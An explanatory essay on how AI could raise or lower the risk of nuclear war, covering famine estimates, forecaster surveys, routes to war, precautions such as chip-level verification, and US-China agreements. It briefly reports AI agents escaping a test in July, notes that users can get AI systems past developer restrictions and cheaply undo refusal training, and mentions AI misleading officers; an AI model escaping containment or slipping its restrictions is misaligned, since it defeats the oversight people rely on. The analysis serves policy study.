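### How many people a nuclear war could kill

The largest estimates of deaths come from famine. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail in countries far from the fighting. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports on the most prominent recent attempt to estimate the consequences, a 2022 study led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Her team combined models of climate, crops and fisheries for six sizes of war, including these three:

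| Weapons used on cities | Soot | Fall in crop calories | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons (India and Pakistan) | 5 million tonnes | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons (India and Pakistan) | 47 million tonnes | up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons (mainly the US, its allies and Russia) | 150 million tonnes | about 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

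The last column assumes that countries stop exporting food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. If the world shared its food evenly, there would be enough for everyone after the smallest war. If people also ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing at home, there would be enough even after the war in the second row. The 2.5 billion figure therefore depends partly on how governments would treat one another's citizens. The largest war is also an extreme case, since it uses 4,400 warheads on cities, while New START allowed the United States and Russia 3,100 deployed warheads between them.

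The harder dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 researchers at the Los Alamos laboratory simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons and found that too little would get there to cause a long global cooling. Critics, including one of Xia's co-authors, replied that the simulation used a thinly built suburb with too little to burn. A later study at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that when fuel is sparse, the soot stays low and rain soon removes it, but dense fuel can feed fires that lift enough soot to cool the climate for years. Real cities differ in how much fuel they contain. Hiroshima, built largely of wood, had a firestorm in 1945, and Nagasaki did not.

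Xia's team points out that smoke from large forest fires in Canada and Australia rose into the stratosphere and spread around the world. This supports the claim that sunlight can heat soot and lift it. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest war in the study would produce 250 times as much.

The dispute could change the estimated death toll by billions, but it matters less for judging whether a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. In the smallest war in the table, the blasts and fires alone would kill 27 million people, well over the 10 million threshold.

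### What forecasters expect

Williams and colleagues put the same question to superforecasters and to members of the American public.

| Group | Median chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | Range of the middle half of answers | Median as a yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 nuclear experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | about 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | about 0.05% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% | about 0.5% |

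The experts who gave high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low estimates pointed to the long record of deterrence, and some thought that killing 10 million people would take a much larger exchange than leaders would allow. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters have been able to learn from their mistakes on this subject. The superforecasters have better records on other political questions, but those questions usually resolve within a few years and concern more common events. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but they may have thought the danger was large before they began studying it.

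Estimates can differ far more than the table suggests. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) recounts that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02%, about four million times the lowest. Forecasters also disagree more as the outcome becomes more extreme. In a 2022 tournament described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, experts and superforecasters were further apart on extinction through nuclear war than on shorter-term nuclear questions.

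### A dangerous decade, whenever it starts

None of these estimates isolates the effect of AI, but a simple calculation shows how much a dangerous transition could add to the risk. If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose p is normally 0.3% and the arrival of advanced AI doubles it for ten years. The ten-year risk then rises from about 3.0% to 5.8%. The result is the same whether the ten years begin in 2027 or 2047, because the formula depends on the length of the transition, not its starting date.

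| Length of the dangerous period | Normal risk (0.3% a year) | Doubled risk (0.6% a year) | Tenfold risk (3% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 5 years | 1.5% | 3.0% | 14% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 5.8% | 26% |
| 20 years | 5.8% | 11% | 46% |

Two years at ten times the normal yearly risk are about as dangerous as ten years at twice the normal risk. Moving AI through its dangerous phase quickly therefore reduces the total risk only if it shortens the phase by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

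Both inputs are illustrative. A yearly chance of 0.3% is close to the experts' median for a war that kills 10 million people, and a broader definition of nuclear war would justify a higher number. With the superforecasters' 0.05%, doubling the risk raises the ten-year total only from 0.5% to 1.0%. There is even less evidence for the doubling. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* includes one researcher's guess that AI systems with limited abilities make nuclear war about 30% more likely over 30 years. A rise of that size would take the ten-year risk from 3.0% to 3.8%.

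The starting date could still matter indirectly, for instance if a new arms treaty had lowered the normal risk by then.

### Six routes to war

Whether AI would raise the risk at all is open to argument. In 2025 Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. RAND, where all four work, summarises the six routes:

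- AI makes a state so much stronger that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Leaders start a preventive war because they fear a rival's future strength.
- AI reduces the cost of war in lives and money, so aggression looks cheaper.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders turn public anger against a foreign enemy.
- Military AI does something that nobody intended.
- AI gives leaders false or very hawkish advice.

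Burdette and his co-authors think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage a crisis rather than escalate it, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis procedures catch some mistakes.

The fourth route has a precedent. In 1982 Argentina's military rulers, facing protests and a failing economy, invaded the Falkland Islands, which belonged to nuclear-armed Britain. About 900 people died in the war, which ended in ten weeks without Britain making a nuclear threat against Argentina. The case shows that trouble at home can contribute to a reckless attack, even on a nuclear power, and that such a war can stay limited. We can infer little from it about a war between two nuclear powers.

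The third route is most plausible against weak states. An attacker using an army of drones would lose far fewer soldiers, but the drones would not protect its cities from nuclear retaliation. Lower casualties could still draw great powers into more small conflicts, each of which could lead to a dangerous confrontation.

Even if Burdette and his co-authors are right that each of the six routes is "unlikely" to cause a nuclear war, together the routes could still pose a substantial risk. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of causing one within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then about 3%, enough to double the normal risk in the earlier example.

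Others disagree about whether people are the safeguard or the weak point. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's systems could trigger a nuclear war by magnifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* disagrees, because using nuclear weapons remains a political decision. Both leave the final choice to a person, but they differ over how much AI can distort it. The case of the Chinese ship gives some support to each, since AI misled the officers but they found the mistake in time.

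*AI takeoff and nuclear war* poses the strongest challenge to the reassuring view. It describes a possible "takeoff", in which AI automates scientific research and military technology changes very quickly. States now keep many of their promises because they expect to deal with each other again and can punish cheating. A state that got far enough ahead might no longer fear punishment, so the habits that ended earlier crises might not survive.

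The author distinguishes two ways that peace could fail. Under "fundamental instability", no peaceful arrangement is in everyone's interest, perhaps because nuclear retaliation has become impossible. Under "failure to navigate", a good arrangement exists but leaders fail to reach it, because they misunderstand their position, demand too much or care more about national pride than about their citizens' safety. The author adds a danger that the six routes leave out. A dictator who expected AI to replace soldiers and officials would depend less on other people's support, and so would be freer to start an unpopular war.

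These arguments are theoretical, and the essay cites no case in which rapid technological change destroyed the restraints it describes. Historical evidence supports Burdette and his co-authors, but it comes only from periods when technology changed more slowly. The disagreement is mostly about the pace of change, and the Cold War record cannot settle it.

### How AI could make war less likely

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AGI might promote peace. Fast economic growth could ease tensions, encourage liberal government and leave less to fight over. AGI could supply better information and help monitor arms control agreements. It might be less prone than people to emotion and misjudgement, and it might let states make binding commitments.

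Growth is the weakest of these reasons. Europe in 1914 was richer than ever and its countries traded heavily with one another, yet they went to war. Growth that favours one state also shifts the balance of power, and growth would not create more of the territory that governments dispute, such as Taiwan.

Monitoring has more promise, although the same tools can serve an attacker. Software that counts mobile launchers in satellite images could show that a state was obeying a treaty, but it could also show a rival where to aim. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that an AI inspector trusted by both sides could avoid this problem by examining secret sites and reporting only whether the state had kept its word. An AI arbiter with the power to enforce agreements could also remove the commitment problem behind preventive war, because a rising state could give up its ability to break its promises.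 Both sides would first have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the arbiter, and the paper concedes that the world is a long way from that.

Timing is therefore the main difficulty. The author expects the dangers to arrive before anyone has built these tools and learned to trust them. Suppose that AI doubles the yearly risk for ten years and then cuts it to half its original level. The lower risk would take another 20 years to offset the earlier increase, leaving the total risk over the 30 years at about 8.6%, the same as if AI had never changed it. If trusted tools shortened the dangerous period to five years, the break-even point would come after 15 years instead of 30.

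The same essay gives a reason to worry even without knowing which effect is stronger. AI might be as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold, but the rise would add far more risk than the cut would remove. Starting from 0.3% a year, a tenfold cut lowers the ten-year risk from 3.0% to 0.3%, while a tenfold rise lifts it to 26%, so the average with even odds is about 13%. This result depends heavily on the even odds, for which the essay gives no evidence. If a tenfold cut were nine times as likely as a tenfold rise, the average would be 2.9%, about the same as the original 3.0%.

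### Whether a small chance deserves the word

A danger with only a 6% chance of happening in ten years can still be called catastrophic, because the word describes how bad the outcome would be. People often prepare for disasters that they do not expect. The Dutch built the sea defences of their most populated provinces to withstand a flood that should come only once in 10,000 years. That is a yearly chance of 0.01%, a thirtieth of the chance of nuclear war in the example.

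In that example, doubling the risk adds 2.8 percentage points over ten years. If a nuclear war killed 10 million people, that would mean 280,000 additional expected deaths, and the figure would be much higher for a war that caused a global famine. But multiplying a huge death toll by a guessed probability can make almost any fear look urgent. The estimates from the forecasters who considered London differed by a factor of millions, and a policy based on the highest estimate would have been very different from one based on the lowest.

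The evidence for a risk of nuclear war is stronger than the evidence that AI would add to it. Nuclear arsenals exist, their warning systems have failed before, and even the cautious superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 at one in a hundred. The doubling is a supposition. AI could reasonably be said to contribute to the risk of a catastrophic war, but there is much less reason to think it probably will contribute to one.

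The difference matters most when a government uses the word to justify drastic action. It might bomb a rival's data centres, for example, to avoid a catastrophe. If the bombing carried a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war, it would immediately add slightly more risk than a decade of doubled danger.

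## Precautions that do not need a forecast

A government that bombs a rival's data centres is relying on a forecast of what the rival is about to build. Other precautions need much less certainty. The best ones are useful whether the danger comes soon or decades from now, waste little or bring other benefits if it never comes, and give rivals no new reason for alarm.

Suppose a government can build sturdier links to its nuclear forces for $10 billion. If AI became able to disable the old links, the new ones would cut the chance of a $10 trillion war by one percentage point, an expected benefit of $100 billion. The new links are therefore worth building if there is more than a 10% chance that AI will reach that level while they are in service. Someone who puts that chance at 15% should make the same choice as someone who puts it at 90%.

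Experts on a panel described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026) gave widely varying dates for AGI. Several noted that forecasts had shortened over time and took this as a reason to start planning early. The panel preferred to define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating much of research or shaping military outcomes, instead of by benchmark scores. A plan tied to abilities does not require a predicted date. For example, a navy could decide now that it will change its patrols as soon as its AI can find its own submarines in exercises.

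Five proposals do unequally well by these standards.

| Precaution | Useful if the danger comes within two years? | Useful if AGI never arrives? | Could it alarm a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces that survive an attack | Decoys yes, new submarines no | Yes, against ordinary threats | Yes, if it means more warheads |
| AI industry and infrastructure that can absorb attacks | Partly | Yes, against hackers and accidents | Slightly |
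| Promises of restraint | Yes, if rivals believe them | Hardly, but they may cost little | Slightly, if they hint at secret weapons |
| Clear marks on military AI | Probably not | Yes, since today's AI has military uses | Yes, among excluded states |
| Verification built into chips | Probably not | Somewhat | Yes, if the chips might hide back doors |

### Nuclear forces that survive an attack

A state that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to fire first or to launch on a warning that may be false. This is true with or without advanced AI, so decoys, hidden command posts and computers cut off from outside networks are probably worth the money. In a false alarm like the one in 1979, a president who was confident that enough missiles would survive an attack could wait to see whether anything landed.

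A rival's reaction depends on how a state protects itself. Suppose a state has 100 warheads and expects 10 to survive an attack. If it built another 100, it could expect 20 to survive, but it would also have 200 to use in a first strike. If it instead hid its existing warheads well enough for 20 to survive, it would gain the same protection without increasing the number its rival faces. There is precedent for choosing the less threatening option. Patell and Guest note that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

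Outsiders may still misread the purpose of a build-up. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026, and Perry World House sees the test as a sign that China's motives for expanding its nuclear forces remain uncertain. More missiles might be meant only to guarantee retaliation, but they look much the same as missiles meant for coercion.

A government that doesn't know when advanced AI will arrive can start on decoys and new submarines at the same time. Decoys are quicker to put in place, so they can offer protection in the years before the submarines are ready.

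### The Rideout strategy

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AI in their Rideout strategy, published in April 2026. They want the United States to make its AI companies, data centres and suppliers resilient, and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, while keeping as many choices as possible open to later leaders. They are not trying to win a race to AGI or to slow progress towards it.

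Resilience reduces what a rival can gain by attacking. If a company keeps up-to-date copies of its models at several sites and has spare chips, sabotage that would have stopped its work for six months might stop it for only a week. A rival has much less reason to risk a war for a week's delay. This approach is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable.

Karl Mueller also discusses resilience in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observing that most ways of protecting AI add little offensive power, so they should not make a rival feel much less secure. He considers the ability to identify the source of a secret attack especially valuable, because without it a state cannot threaten to punish the attacker. But he points out that a state has to choose between protecting its AI fully and leaving it exposed to reassure others.

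Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist giving up efficiency unless they see the need. Suppose spare capacity adds $5 billion to the cost of a $50 billion data centre. The company would pay the full $5 billion, but most of the benefit, a lower risk of war, would go to everyone else. The government would probably have to subsidise the extra capacity or require it by law.

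The other half of the strategy is harder to reconcile with reassuring a rival, because a programme to counter the rival's drones or cyberweapons can look like preparation for an attack, as missile defence can.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a similar programme for society as a whole. It would include better protection for power and water systems, public training, and practice at running essential services after an attack. These measures would also help after a hurricane or an ordinary cyberattack, so they are worthwhile even to someone who never expects AGI.

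### Promises of restraint

A leading state can also give its rivals less to fear. Under the strategy that Patell and Guest call restraint, the United States would commit to not threatening other countries' survival, even if AI made it strong enough to do so easily. They argue that this would be in the United States' own interest, because the country would suffer badly in a preventive war started by a rival, even if it won.

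Rivals have two good reasons to doubt such a promise. Patell and Guest call the first the power-shift problem, a version of the commitment problem. The penalty for breaking a promise may look enormous to a country today but trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second, the type-shift problem, is that a country's aims can change. Voters may choose a more aggressive president, or a cautious one may become aggressive once total dominance is within reach.

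Whether a promise can overcome these doubts depends on when the state gives something up for it. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 30 by fighting a war.

- A sunk cost is one that a state pays at once and never gets back, such as the immediate expense of mobilising troops. To avoid a war, a restrained government would pay up to 30 for a gesture of goodwill. An aggressive government would pay up to 130, because it would avoid the war and later gain dominance as well. An expensive gesture therefore cannot show which kind of government made it.
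- Tying hands means arranging to pay a penalty only if the state breaks its word. A president might promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish a betrayal. With a penalty of 120, even an aggressive government would keep the promise. With a penalty of 50, it would make the promise, wait for its advantage and then break it.

Tying hands is the better precaution of the two, because the state suffers a penalty only if it breaks its word. But it is hard to make the penalty large enough to deter that. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might be unable to punish a state that dominated them.

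Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put some of its own assets at risk, for example by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to deal with the host and the rival at the same time.

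If the penalties for breaking a promise are too small, the type-shift problem remains. Suppose a rival would lose 30 in a war today and 300 if an aggressive United States later dominated it. In the model by Patell and Guest, the rival should attack if it sees more than a 10% chance (30/300) that a restrained government will have become aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. If every presidential election carried a 5% chance of bringing in leaders who would permanently abandon the promise, the chance would be 5% after one election and 23% after five. A promise made today would therefore reassure a rival more if AGI arrived soon than if it arrived in twenty years, unless later governments renewed it.

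A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by making the forbidden act impossible, or nearly so. The United States might build AI that could not design a decisive weapon, or that would refuse to do so whoever gave the order. Patell and Guest explain why this is beyond current technology. Users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A rival would also have to be sure that there was no secret system without the restriction. Even a system that refused all military work might invent a better magnetic sensor for hospitals, which a navy could use to hunt submarines. It could also help build a successor with no restrictions.

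Weapons could carry restrictions too. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman missile programmed to disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. This is easier to build than a missile that can identify who started a war, because it only has to track its location. But if nobody could ever lift the restriction, the missile would be useless for retaliation, and the United States would have given up part of its deterrent.

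For the near future, Patell and Guest recommend combining several weaker measures. AI companies could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how their AI should behave. Congress could demand closer oversight of secret weapons programmes and a say before any first strike. Such rules might backfire by suggesting that the United States was about to acquire frightening new weapons. The rules also need to cover private companies, since Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power.

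Promises like these are most useful with a rival who is unsure of American power or intentions. If that rival also expects to catch up in a few years, the promises only have to last until then.

### Keeping military AI recognisable

Treaties with inspections are normally more reliable than promises. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are too entangled to inspect without exposing secrets. By contrast, an inspector who visits a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

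Vaynman and Volpe therefore want governments to make military AI easier to recognise before trying to limit it. They compare military AI with rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved missiles into hardened underground silos in remote areas, while civilian agencies still launched liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground. Officials had made these decisions for other reasons, but the differences allowed observers to tell missiles from space rockets.

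A small group of leading states and companies, which Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel", could deliberately make similar decisions about AI. Its members might put verifiable digital marks on military AI, run it on separate hardware and require that people be able to follow its reasoning. They would supply military AI only to countries that accepted these rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to exports of nuclear technology. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets.

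A cartel seems more practical to Vaynman and Volpe than rules set by the United States alone, since American chip restrictions did not stop DeepSeek from building competitive models. An agreement only between Washington and Beijing would leave out companies and other governments that matter. Vaynman and Volpe expect AGI within five to ten years, but say that their analysis does not depend strongly on this date and also applies to current AI.

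Digital marks would not solve the dual-use problem, however. A state that wanted to cheat could leave its most dangerous software unmarked, so the absence of a mark would not prove that a system is civilian. Requiring separate hardware for military AI would also conflict with recent practice, since the Pentagon could hardly have adopted a Gemini model in four days under such a requirement. The members of a cartel would have to give up some of that speed, and each would worry that the others had not.

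Early rules could make later cheating harder. Vaynman and Volpe note that Iran had a harder time hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Verification built into chips

Nuclear inspectors could often rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors used a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument that can show in advance what harm an AI model might do.

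Measuring what chips do may be easier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to every powerful AI chip and enclosing both in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could produce evidence about how the chip had been working. For example, it might show that the chip had not taken part in a training run above a certain size, ideally without revealing the model or its data. It could also make the chip follow agreed rules in future.

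Rivals would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the American NSA deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a state might fear a similar back door in a chip its rival designed. One answer is to use two processors, each made by a different bloc, and have the chip lock if their outputs do not match. Each bloc could also build its own case, with one fitted inside the other. This duplication might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

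Inspectors would also watch the factories and test random samples of the finished chips. If they tested one chip in a thousand, their chance of catching a cheat would depend on how many chips the cheat had altered.

| Altered chips | Chance that testers examine at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling would therefore work best against a state that secretly trained a large model, because the state would need thousands of altered chips. Sampling would do little to prevent the theft of a finished model, for which one altered chip might be enough.

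Timing is a greater difficulty. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several more years to develop, and millions of powerful chips without it are already in use. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip carried a guarantee processor, half of all chips would have one after a year and seven-eighths after three years. But a state could still hoard the old chips. Aarne and Petrie would require owners to register these older chips.

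This precaution would therefore help little if AGI arrived in 2027, but much more if it arrived in 2040. Starting now would still make sense for someone who doesn't know which date to expect, particularly because companies are already developing some of the components for commercial reasons.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have accepted much less than these proposals would require. Most of their commitments are short statements about keeping people in control.

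| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | The United States, Britain and France promise human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | A political pledge, which China and Russia did not join |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Agreed, without inspections |
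| September 2026, before Xi's visit to Washington | American officials suggest that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security | Proposed |
| September 2026, during the visit | Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House | Agreed in outline, without enforcement |

The 2022 pledge is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers the information that leaders use, whereas Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. A president could honour the 2024 statement while relying on a false warning from an AI system that nobody had checked. Perry World House observes that governments have readily disavowed letting AI launch nuclear weapons on its own but have yet to renounce it formally.

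Still, human control of nuclear weapons is a good subject for an early agreement. Such an agreement would require little of states, would not weaken their deterrents and would not go out of date as AI improves. Fujimoto and Benz worry that AI will change during the years that arms control talks usually take. Perry World House replies that the pace at which armed forces adopt AI matters more, and expects that pace to be slow. This reply is more convincing for a rule about who may order a launch than for a limit on a particular model, which could be obsolete before the talks end.

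The talks in September 2026 were more about communication. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, recounts that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi's visit, and American officials there proposed the notification system. The two governments then described the results of the summit differently. According to the Chinese account, they "can continue their dialogue on AI" and agree that AI "must be kept under human control". The White House gave more detail, announcing the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November.

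Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and aim to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. They do not slow down either country's AI or change the balance of power. In a comparable Cold War agreement from 1972, the American and Soviet navies accepted rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres at sea without giving up any ships.

A channel for governments to warn each other about AI incidents could be useful even with today's AI. If the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have suspected an attack by the American government. A prompt warning could have prevented a dangerous response if Chinese officials believed it. They would have had reason to doubt it, because a government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The channel also works only if officials answer. China's defence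 minister declined to speak to his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon.

Security experts have suggested going further. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for a promise to be enough, but sees it as a basis for other measures. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Two of its leaders, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the retired American general John Allen, wrote in 2020 about placing some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons. Neither government has made the promise Mazarr wants or adopted a list of forbidden targets.
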